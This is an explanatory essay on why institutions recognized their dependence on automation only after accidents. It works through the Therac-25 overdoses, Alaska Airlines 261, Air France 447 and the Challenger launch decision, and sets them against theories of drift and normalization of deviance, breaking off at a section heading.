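# Why transfers of control to automation were recognized only after failures

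## Load-bearing automation and what counts as recognizing it

Automation is the use of machines, now mostly software, to do what people or simpler devices did before. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a trading program places orders on a stock exchange, a protective relay disconnects a faulty power line, and government software calculates what a citizen owes. Such systems often begin as aids, and if one fails, a person or a separate safety device can still do the job. Later, that backup may no longer be enough, even though the equipment looks much the same. In finance, aviation, medicine, electric power and government, the institutions in charge have repeatedly acknowledged this change only after an accident, a market collapse or a scandal.

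People still dispute why institutions were so late to acknowledge their dependence on automation. To ask the question properly, we need to know when the dependence began and when the institution admitted it. To date either one, we must first define the dependence and what would count as admitting it.

### Terms and tests

A *transfer of control* occurs when a function passes from people, or from an independent safeguard, to an automated system that then determines the outcome in ordinary operation. The test is to compare what determined the outcome on an ordinary working day before the change with what determined it on one after. For example, a pharmacist might once have calculated each dose but now sign off on doses that a program calculates. If the pharmacist almost never changes the dose, the transfer to the program is complete, even if nothing has gone wrong.

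A transfer of control may be harmless if something else can compensate when the automation fails. Automation is *load-bearing* when no person or independent mechanism could do so in the time available. The test is to imagine the system giving a wrong output now, with no alarm, and then to name who or what would catch it and how long they would have. A clerk who finds errors at the end of the month protects against a slow billing mistake, but not against a machine that does its damage in a second.

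Let *p* be the chance that the automation gives a dangerous output, and *q* the chance that nothing else then stops the harm. The chance of harm is *p* × *q*. A system is load-bearing when *q* is close to 1, though how close is a matter of degree, and some doubt that the term marks any definite point. A transfer of control can raise *q* from almost 0 to almost 1 without changing *p*, so the change doesn't show up in the automation's performance record.

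Engineers have a formal test similar to this one. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes the "software control categories" of MIL-STD-882E, a system safety standard. The categories grade how much control software has over hazardous functions and how much redundancy there is against its faults. Category 1 means complete autonomous control. The more control the software has, the more effort its makers must put into assuring its reliability.

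The *fallback* is the person, procedure or device expected to take over when the automation fails. Many organizations do no more than name one. A fallback passes the test only if information about the failure reaches it from a source other than the failed system, and it has the means and time to act. If hospital alerts stop without an error message, for instance, the doctor who is supposed to step in has no reason to do so.

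*Formal authority* belongs to whoever is entitled to decide, and *effective control* belongs to whoever or whatever actually determines the outcome. Aghion and Tirole draw a similar distinction in economics. Their *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* separates the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and argues that effective control depends on who has the information. Their theory concerns people in organizations, and a program has no interests of its own to pursue, so only part of the theory applies to automation, but the point about information applies well. One can test for a gap between formal authority and effective control by asking whether the person whom the manual or statute entitles to decide could have decided otherwise, given what that person was able to see.

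*Knowledge* means that some individual or group is aware of the dependence, whether or not the institution acts on it. One letter or memorandum from the time is enough to establish it. *Recognition* requires a dated document in which the responsible institution records that the automation is load-bearing and names someone to answer for it. An engineer's worry over lunch and a consultant's report that the company files away count only as knowledge. The *recognition lag* is the time between the automation becoming load-bearing and its recognition.

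### Two radiation machines and one fault

Two machines for treating cancer illustrate most of these terms and come closer to a controlled comparison than accidents usually allow. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-20 with the French company CGR and later designed the Therac-25 on its own. Both are linear accelerators, which direct a beam of electrons at a tumor. The electrons treat tumors near the surface directly. For deeper tumors, the machine puts a metal target in the beam to produce X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced the history together from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. They could obtain little information about how AECL managed its software work, so the company's reasoning has to be partly inferred.

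In such a dual-mode machine, X-ray treatment needs an electron beam with roughly 100 times the current used for electron treatment, because a cone-shaped filter in the beam's path absorbs much of the output. A rotating turntable holds the filter and target for X-ray mode and the magnets that spread the beam for electron mode. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, a dangerously concentrated beam reaches the patient.

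On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the beam, and mechanical interlocks, devices that block operation unless a condition holds, protected against other hazards. The older CGR machine it was based on could run without a computer, and adding one only made it more convenient to use. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of these hardware protections. Software now both positioned the turntable and checked its position. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative* describes the hardware safety mechanisms as having been "transferred to the software", which is a transfer of control in the sense defined above.

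The two machines also shared program code that contained a fault. An operator preparing an electron treatment would sometimes type "x" for X-ray out of habit, notice the mistake, move the cursor up, and change the entry to "e". The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's bending magnets and checked for edits only at the start. If the operator finished the correction within those eight seconds, as a practiced typist could, the routine that set the beam did not detect it. Another routine, running at the same time, did read the new entry and moved the turntable to match. The beam was then set for X-rays while the turntable was positioned for electrons, and the program did not check whether the two agreed.

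This fault gave two patients in Tyler, Texas, fatal overdoses from the Therac-25 in March and April 1986, while on the Therac-20 it blew fuses. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on the center's Therac-20, which students trained on, tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class began, then gave no trouble for months. After hearing of the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that the blown fuses coincided with certain editing sequences. The machine's protective circuits had been preventing the beam from turning on. The fault had produced visible symptoms ever since the center acquired the machine, but the staff saw them as a nuisance and had no reason to look for a lethal error.

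In the notation above, *p* came from the same coding error on both machines, and only *q* differed. Three decades later, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, made the general point that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because safety depends on the system around it. The comparison has limits, because the machines also differed in beam design and energy, and the investigators tied only the Tyler fault to both. A different error caused the last Therac-25 accident, and nobody has established which errors caused the first three. But for the one fault the machines certainly shared, whether it led to a blown fuse or a death depended on whether anything besides the software protected the patient.

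The operator could not make up for the missing circuits. She had formal authority over the treatment, since she entered the prescription, turned the beam on, and chose whether to proceed after a pause. But at Tyler in March 1986, the screen showed that the machine had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, because the overdose had saturated the chambers that measured it. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which her documentation explained only as "dose input 2". Such stops were routine, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken, but working monitors would not have saved the patient from the first burst, which simulations later put at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second. A usual treatment dose is around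 200 rads. When a second patient was overdosed in April, the intercom worked and the operator ran in at once, but the patient died three weeks later.

### The safety analysis of March 1983

AECL had an early chance to notice all this in March 1983, when it performed a safety analysis in the form of a fault tree, a few months after the commercial version became available. An analyst who draws a fault tree starts from a hazard, such as a beam of the wrong energy, and works backward to the events that could produce it. If any one of several events would be enough, the tree has an OR gate, and for rare independent events the probabilities roughly add. If several events must happen together, it has an AND gate, and the probabilities of independent events multiply. A hardware interlock appears as an AND gate because the hazard requires both a computer error and an interlock failure. Without the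 interlock, the computer error leads directly to the hazard, so the estimated risk depends on the probability the analyst assigns to that error.

*Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's (1995) book on software safety, sets out the assumptions behind AECL's numbers. AECL assumed that extensive testing, on a simulator and in the field, had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. That excluded the kind of failure that later burned patients. AECL also assumed that software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying, which is true, but a design error is present from the first day and can cause a failure without any wear. Finally, it assumed that when a computer goes wrong in operation, the cause is a faulty component or a random disturbance from alpha particles or electromagnetic noise. Under these assumptions, "computer failure" could only mean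 hardware failure inside the computer.

The tree therefore did contain boxes for the computer, and at a glance it might have seemed to cover the matter. AECL entered a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, for "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million, for "Computer selects wrong mode." It justified neither figure. With probabilities this small, the computer had almost no effect on the calculated total, even though it had nearly full responsibility for safety. If another branch under the same OR gate had a probability of one in a million, for example, adding 10⁻¹¹ would change the total by one part in a hundred thousand.

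AECL could not have done enough testing to support such figures. The company's quality assurance manager once told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, and under questioning he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even without a single fault, that many hours would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was below about one in 900 hours. Leveson notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, a good record by most standards, which AECL took as a sign of safety. But one overdose in tens of thousands of uses is thousands of times more frequent than one in 250 million, if the figure for the wrong mode is read as a chance per treatment.

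The regulator's procedure offered no better opportunity to notice that safety now depended on software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a pre-market notification for the Therac-25, in which a manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. Someone needed to ask whether a machine that relies on software for its interlocks is equivalent to one with separate interlock circuits.

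### "Not possible"

Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. AECL's answers to the hospitals early in that period show how people can keep trusting a design despite considerable evidence against it.

In June 1985, a woman being treated in Marietta, Georgia, felt a burning heat, and the technician told her a burn was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. He asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and three days later AECL's engineers called to say it could not. In July, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads while the display read "no dose". AECL suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable, could not reproduce the failure, and redesigned the switch arrangement anyway. It then told hospitals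 the change had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. In its final incident report to the FDA, however, AECL conceded that it could not be firm about the cause.

This number also did harm by misleading hospital staff. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin, and the staff asked AECL about it. AECL's technical support supervisor replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the damage, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the promised improvement of five orders of magnitude. They even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL had multiplied the small failure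 probability of a microswitch by those of the other interlocks. If so, the company had again left the software out of its calculation.

In March 1986, after the first Tyler accident, an AECL engineer reportedly said again that the machine could not overdose a patient. According to Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, AECL staff also told him that they knew of no other accidents. They suggested that an electrical fault in the building was the cause. An independent engineering firm found no such fault, and the hospital returned the machine to service on April 7. Four days later, it burned a second patient there. Hager and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager told them to type faster. They then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

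### Recognition, and how late it came

Several people knew of the dependence before the responsible institutions recognized it. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic concluded that the turntable needed a position check independent of the computer. In November the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL to install one, but AECL did not. The Vancouver clinic built an extra interlock for its own machine, and AECL called it redundant when users discussed it in the summer of 1986. That fall, Still asked in a users' newsletter whether safety relied too much on the software interlocks.

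After Tyler, AECL's position began to shift. Its first corrective plan, in June 1986, included a circuit to shut down the beam independently of the software. But in September the company assured the FDA that the plan virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those at Tyler. It had not yet installed the changes on January 17, 1987, when a second patient at Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the 86 prescribed. The cause this time was a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip its check of the turntable. An AECL quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident.

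The FDA now concluded that nobody could rely on the software alone for safe operation. On February 10, 1987 it declared the Therac-25 defective under US law, told AECL that the turntable needed a hardware interlock, and asked the company to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatments. In an internal memorandum eight days later, the agency admitted that it could not find every way the software might fail. In May the FDA classified the correction as a Class I recall, its most serious kind. By July AECL's final plan included independent hardware that would shut the machine down after a single excessive pulse, and a device on the turntable that showed operators its exact position.

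By this definition, recognition came in February 1987, when a responsible institution recorded the dependence and named the company that had to answer for it. The automation had been load-bearing since the first treatments, in about 1983, so recognition lagged by roughly four years, including some 20 months after the first overdose. One could argue for an earlier date, such as the Canadian letter of November 1985 or AECL's plan of June 1986. That would shorten the lag to between two and a half and three and a half years, but recognition came after the first injury whichever date is chosen.

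Unlike the 1983 fault tree, a later AECL study included software failures in its calculation. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that the company assigned software events a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, though Leveson and Turner doubt that any single rate can be right for every kind of software error. AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty path in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give high confidence in them. AECL fitted both functions with interlocks independent of the computer, although it had once put the probability of a failure in energy selection at one in a hundred billion.

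### A transfer with no person in it

The Therac-25 is an unusually clear case in one respect, because AECL's decision to leave out protections that the Therac-20 had was an engineering choice on a particular product, which someone could have written down, along with its consequence, the day it was made. AECL made that choice sometime between building a hardwired prototype in 1976 and having the computerized commercial version ready in late 1982. Leveson and Turner could not document its motive, but they observe that companies were increasingly dropping hardware backups because of the expense or because they trusted software more.

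The load here passed from circuits and mechanical stops to a program. The program displaced no one, whereas discussions of automation usually concern people displaced by machines. The operator sat at a console as before and kept all her formal authority, and her work became easier. Nobody lost a task, so nobody could complain of losing one. A definition that counted only transfers from people would miss this case, so the definition above also includes transfers from independent safeguards.

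If a choice this discrete could go unrecognized for about four years, less distinct changes should be even harder to catch. There are six main explanations for why institutions miss them. The first is drift into failure, in which a system moves toward an accident through small adaptations, each reasonable to the people who make it. The second is normalization of deviance, in which reviewers see a warning sign but formally accept it and make it part of the new standard. The third is diffused responsibility, or the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a change that no one of them has the duty to report it. Fourth, people may have no reason to examine control that works well, and its failures can be silent. A fifth, less forgiving explanation is that somebody knew, and the people with the power to act disregarded the knowledge. Finally, skeptics doubt that there was a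 definite point when control passed to automation, and suspect that hindsight bias makes people see one after the accident.

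## Drift by small and reasonable steps

The Therac-25's dependence on software began with a single design decision. The drift explanation covers cases where dependence builds up through small changes. Someone relaxes a rule slightly, nothing goes wrong, and the next change starts from the relaxed rule. After enough of these changes a protection is gone, though nobody chose to remove it. On this view, institutions recognize a transfer of control late because no single step was large enough to make anyone record it.

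### How the idea developed

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave an early and influential account of this kind of drift. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he studied the public inquiries into three major disasters and concluded that each had been developing for years. He called this stage the incubation period. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), it is the second of six stages, between a normal starting point and the event that sets off the disaster. In passages collected in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, he describes incubation as a time when events that contradict the organization's beliefs about its hazards build up, and people either miss or misread them. For instance, a conspicuous problem may distract everyone from a larger one, or managers may dismiss a complaint because it comes from an outsider.

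Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed a reason why such changes would keep going in one direction. He pictured an organization's work as a point moving within three boundaries. The first is economic failure, the second is the most work people will accept, and the third is the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which there may be an accident. He compared the everyday variation in how people work to the random motion of molecules in a gas, but with two pressures constantly acting on it. Management presses for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work toward the third boundary.

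Rasmussen gave no equation, but a simple one illustrates the idea. If the work starts at a distance *d* from the safety boundary and the pressures move it closer at an average speed *v*, it will cross after an average time of *d*/*v*, however much the speed varies from day to day. A wider margin or weaker pressure delays the crossing without preventing it. A steady push the other way could prevent it, and Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could provide that push, but only while they continued.

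People inside the organization constantly get information about how close they are to the first two boundaries, since costs appear in the accounts and staff feel overwork. They get very little about the third. Rasmussen attributes this to hazardous systems having several layers of protection, so that neglecting one has no immediate, visible effect. How close one person is to the boundary also depends on what other people have done. If two independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, both fail together once in ten thousand times. If another department lets the second safeguard lapse, harm becomes a hundred times more likely for the people who rely on the first, although nothing in their own work has changed.

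Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had decided on the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, the number of passengers, the schedule and the crew's routines. They were trying to save time or money in their own departments, and none of them could easily see in their daily work how the decisions combined.

Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, found something similar in military operations. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called the mechanism practical drift, in which people's actions slowly diverge from written procedure.

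In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker brought these ideas together as "drift into failure" and emphasized how success misleads people. A manager can measure how much money a longer maintenance interval saves, but has no comparable measure of how much it reduces safety. Each safe landing seems to confirm that the last change was harmless, so people feel justified in making another.

### Alaska Airlines 261

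Dekker's main example, now the standard one, concerns maintenance and involves no transfer of control to automation. In January 2000 an MD-80 airliner operating as Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California after a mechanism in its tail failed. A motor turned a long threaded rod, called a jackscrew, inside a nut to move the horizontal part of the tail up and down. The threads carried about 5,000 pounds and needed grease to keep them from wearing away. Mechanics had to check the wear by measuring the looseness between the screw and the nut.

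Dekker traces how the intervals for both jobs grew:

| Date | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300 to 350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

After 1985 no single change lengthened the lubrication interval by more than about 60 percent, but by 1996 the interval was roughly eight times what the manufacturer had first advised. Some of the increases were a side effect of the airline spacing out a package of routine checks that included lubricating the jackscrew. In 1996 the airline began scheduling lubrication every eight months, with no limit on flight hours. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators kept revising the guidance for such schedules,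 and Dekker argues that each extension made sense to the people who approved it.

Drift also changed what counted as a problem. Before 1985, a mechanic could have reported a missed wear check at 2,500 hours as an incident. By 1996, the rules allowed nearly four times as long between checks. Nobody had to keep the measurements, so no one could have compared them over time and seen the wear increasing.

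Some details of the case fit the theory less well. In 1985 the airline doubled the interval between wear checks from 2,500 to 5,000 hours, passing the manufacturer's 3,600 in one step, which anyone who compared the two numbers could have seen. At the aircraft's last wear check, in 1997, the looseness was exactly at the permitted limit. The maintenance staff deliberated for six days, measured again, got a better reading and released the aircraft without replacing any parts. They had noticed the warning and made a decision about it, rather than missing a gradual change. The recovered jackscrew also showed no sign of adequate grease from the last scheduled lubrication, so its condition cannot have come from the longer interval alone. The official investigators wrote of deficiencies in maintenance and oversight. Dekker replied that such words describe the end result but do not explain why nobody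 saw the deficiencies at the time.

### Pilots as the fallback for the autopilot

In an airliner cockpit, drift would transfer control to the automation. Autopilots hold a course precisely, save fuel and reduce the crew's workload, so both of Rasmussen's pressures favor using them. Leaving the autopilot on is sensible on any given flight, but it gives the pilots less practice at flying by hand, which they must do when the autopilot disconnects. The captain keeps formal authority throughout, while the automation determines the flight path for most of the flight.

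Loss of practice raises *q*, the chance that nothing stops the harm once the automation has failed. When such failures are very rare, *q* can rise for years without anyone noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automation fails dangerously once in 100,000 flights and that crews fail to cope once in 100 of those cases. An airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect one accident in 50 years. If crews failed to cope ten times as often, it would expect one in five years, and it might well go several years without any sign of the change.

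As early as April 1989, a human factors research plan from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, listed pilots' reversion to manual control and their proficiency with automated systems among the subjects that needed research (FAA, 1989). By the definitions used here, the plan shows only knowledge, because it proposed to study a possible weakness and did not record that the automation was load-bearing.

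The FAA took a larger step after a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 people. The crew and the autopilot had worked against each other. The FAA assembled a team to study how crews interact with automation and published its findings in *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The team was mostly concerned that pilots did not understand what the automation was doing or would do next. In its summary, the team also asked the FAA to make sure training covered "basic airmanship", to encourage training in advanced maneuvers, and to reconsider how much recent practice long-haul crews needed, with more chances to practice takeoffs and landings. The trade publication AIN (2014) later noted that manual flying was already a concern in 1996.

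Regulators took the work seriously but did not act on it quickly. In January 1997 a British minister told Parliament that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority was considering the 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997). Nine years later the Flight Safety Foundation (2006) announced that an FAA advisory committee and a joint safety team had begun a study to update the 1996 findings. Another Foundation article reported that airline pilots tested had not maintained the manual skills they were thought to have, and that some airlines had added simulator sessions in response.

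### Air France 447

The new study was still under way on June 1, 2009, when Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings were false for about a minute at most. The inconsistent readings caused the autopilot and the automatic thrust control to disconnect, and the flight controls to switch to a mode with less protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled, and it hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

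The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found in its July 2012 final report that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that situation, and never recognized the stall, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could make it start again.

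As a fallback, the crew had much that the Therac-25's operator lacked. They knew that the autopilot had disconnected, had working controls, and at first had time. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and kept control. So the fallback existed but was unreliable, and *q* was somewhere between 0 and 1.

It is less certain that drift had made the pilots' manual flying unreliable. The BEA found that the copilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. That gap in training could have existed from the start, whereas the drift account would fit a skill that pilots once had and lost through disuse. The accident does show that airlines and regulators had counted on a skill that these pilots had not been trained in.

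### Recognition in 2013, and the rules since

In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a non-binding safety alert. The agency reported that an analysis of flight data had found more errors in manual handling, warned that continuous use of automatic systems does not maintain manual skills, and encouraged airlines to let their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

The FAA received the updated study that September, and AIN's *Flight Deck Automation Group Publishes Recommendations* (2013) reported its public release that autumn. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), whose members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities, first found that pilots frequently reduce operational risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Its second finding was that pilots had weaknesses in manual flying, including when they take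 over from the automation, and in maintaining the necessary skills. Together, these findings mean that the system relies on pilots as a fallback, but they are less prepared for that role than they should be.

Of all the documents so far, this one comes closest to recognition as defined earlier, but it is less clear whom it made answerable. The group recommended that airlines adopt policies on manual flying and give pilots opportunities to practice it. The policies were to stress that pilots remain responsible for the flight path at all times. Pilots are the fallback when automation fails, so they would be among those answerable for their own weakness in that role.

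In November 2013 the FAA issued a binding training rule that airlines had to follow from March 2019. Pilots must now practice recovering from full stalls and upsets in simulators. They must also use simulators to practice flying manually at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and during instrument departures and arrivals. Congress had ordered much of this training in 2010, after a regional airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. In November 2022 the FAA published guidance that encourages airlines to give pilots practice in manual flying during normal operations, but it set no minimum amount.

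In a January 2016 audit, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitor automation or fly manually, and was poorly placed to determine how often they flew by hand. Alaska's mechanics had measured the wear on the jackscrew before the numbers were lost, but nobody had collected that basic figure for manual flying. Without such a record, nobody can date the point at which pilots stopped being an adequate fallback, so the recognition lag for manual flying cannot be calculated.

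### What pilots had lost

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their performance, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practiced. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step, and recognizing instrument failures. Performance on these tasks was related to how often pilots' minds had wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

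These results support only part of the drift account. If lack of practice wore away all manual skills at a similar rate, control of the aircraft should have suffered too. The study also tested only 16 pilots and did not measure them earlier in their careers, so it cannot show that any skill had declined. But it does suggest where to look for a loss, because a pilot could pass a check of holding altitude by hand and still be poor at working out what has gone wrong. On Air France 447, the crew's failure to diagnose the stall mattered at least as much as how they moved the controls.

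### What could count against drift

Critics object that anyone who knows how a history ended can find drift in it. An investigator who reads back from a crash through twenty years of records will find changes that seem to lead up to it, and experiments on hindsight bias give good reason to distrust that impression. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, also points out, in a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, that accident investigations sample only systems that failed and leave out systems with the same characteristics that did not.

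A record of small relaxations like those at Alaska Airlines supports the drift theory only if such records are much more common before accidents than elsewhere. But Dekker writes that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes". If so, nearly every system would have such a record, whether or not it had an accident, and finding one would tell us almost nothing. In another work, quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching text on safety, Dekker allows that safe outcomes may be preceded by as many departures from procedure as accidents are. The same text quotes Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, who thinks drift is usually toward success, as people gradually learn to handle uncertainty.

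Dekker's history of Alaska 261 does not meet this objection, because it follows one airline. A better test would compare jackscrew wear across airlines that flew the same aircraft on different maintenance schedules. If airlines with longer intervals did not have more wear, the lengthening intervals would be a poor explanation of the crash. Researchers in the field know that measurement is difficult. *Drifting into failure*, a 2014 review of theories of incubation, judges them partly on how well they can track a change in safety margins over time.

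Drift does not seem to explain the Therac-25 accidents, because AECL removed the hardware backups in a single large decision. That decision could be described as a small step in an industry-wide drift away from hardware backups, but if any large decision can be redescribed this way, no evidence could count against drift. Some surprising accidents may not result from drift at all. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) argues from the failure of an airliner's fuselage in 1988 that some accidents involve no error that anyone could have foreseen.

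The 1996 report tests a different part of the theory, the claim that people cannot see drift while it is happening. Turner counted events as incubating only if people missed or misperceived them, so by his definition anything the FAA's team saw clearly was no longer incubating. Rasmussen's claim was more limited and concerned people making decisions within their own part of a system. The team had a wider view, because it included people from the FAA, NASA and the European authorities, with advisers from three universities, and gathered incident reports, research and accounts of difficulties in training. It concluded that the weaknesses existed across the fleet, including in types of aircraft with no accidents, and warned that more accidents could follow if nobody acted soon.

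So people can see the direction of a drift if they look across the whole system. But the team could not tell how near the boundary was, and it began looking only after Nagoya. Its advice that airlines rebalance training to cover automation properly was reasonable, but it may have added to the pressure on manual practice, because where training hours are fixed, more time on automation leaves less for other training.

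After 1996, though, the FAA knew about the problem, so lack of awareness alone cannot explain why it was slow to act. The team had written that economic pressures discourage safety changes that have no strong tie to an accident. Seventeen years later, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group observed that the low accident rate made it very hard to justify new safety rules on cost-benefit grounds. The pressure toward efficiency that Rasmussen described had helped reduce the safety margin, and now it also made the margin harder to restore.

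## Normalization of deviance and warnings officially accepted

When Alaska Airlines' maintenance staff found the jackscrew worn to its limit in 1997, they measured it again, got a better reading and released the aircraft. Drift explains changes too small for anyone to notice, so it does not explain this decision, which the staff made after noticing the wear. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how competent people can examine a warning carefully and still approve going ahead. She called this process the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

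### What Vaughan meant

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarizes the book's argument that engineers and managers at NASA kept meeting evidence of a problem and together developed an understanding of it that let them carry on as if nothing were wrong. When a piece of equipment behaved in a way nobody had predicted, the people responsible acknowledged the increased risk, analyzed it by the approved methods, and formally classified it as acceptable. They then judged the next surprise against what they had already accepted instead of the original design.

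Suppose reviewers will accept damage up to an amount *m* beyond the worst they have accepted before. After *n* rounds they may have accepted damage of *n* × *m*, although they never approved a step larger than *m*. Drift also proceeds by small steps, but normalization of deviance should leave a written record of the warning, the analysis and the signatures.

The word "deviance" is misleading, because it suggests that people broke rules. In the shuttle case, the hardware deviated from the engineers' predictions, while the people followed NASA's procedures closely. Later writers often use "normalization of deviance" to mean habitual corner-cutting. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, describes deviations from safety protocols becoming ingrained in an organization. Vaughan thinks a similar process may help explain real violations elsewhere, but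 she concluded that nobody broke a rule in deciding to launch Challenger.

### The shuttle's O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Like the Alaska Airlines crash, the accident involved no transfer of control to automation. The shuttle's solid rocket boosters were built in segments, with rubber seals called O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping between them. Vaughan reconstructed nearly ten years of decisions about the boosters from interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors.

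The engineers had not predicted any damage to the boosters. But the shuttle was a new kind of vehicle, designed for reuse, and they expected to repair something after every flight. Most flights had no trouble with the boosters, and when damage appeared, it seemed random. Each time, the engineers found a local cause, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to assure themselves that the problem was within acceptable limits. The boosters would return undamaged from the next flights, and then a new problem would appear. The engineers had no readings from the O-rings in flight, so they could learn about a problem only after a flight had ended.

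Before every launch, the group of engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had to defend its conclusions in the Flight Readiness Review, a formal process with several layers. People from outside the group also took part, and their job was to find flaws. NASA could not launch until the group had found each component an "Acceptable Risk", a status the boosters received repeatedly. Vaughan thinks the group might have questioned that status if the damage had occurred on every flight or shown a clear pattern.

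There was a pattern, but nobody had plotted it. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the recommendation by telephone. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' charts that undercut their argument, and harshly challenged the engineers. Thiokol's representatives left the line to confer, and its managers overruled the engineers. The engineers still objected, but the people at the other two sites did not know this, and the engineers were unaware that people elsewhere expected a cancellation.

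The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear correlation. The engineers had had the data for this comparison all along. Without the comparison, the earlier finding of acceptable risk stood, and anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to argue against years of approvals.

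### Structural secrecy

NASA had many reviewers outside the booster group, but none of them noticed the trend. Vaughan attributes this to *structural secrecy*, the way an organization's structure and its relations with its regulators keep people from knowing what happens elsewhere, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists use language that others do not understand, summaries leave things out, and reports arrive faster than anyone can read them.

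The shuttle had about 60 million parts, and senior officials depended on each group to explain its own. They could challenge the booster group's analysis, but they could not easily discover a wrong assumption beneath it. This weakens the protection that several layers of review seem to provide. Two independent reviews that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred, but if the second reviewer relies entirely on the first reviewer's analysis, the two will still miss nearly one in ten.

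### The amoral calculator

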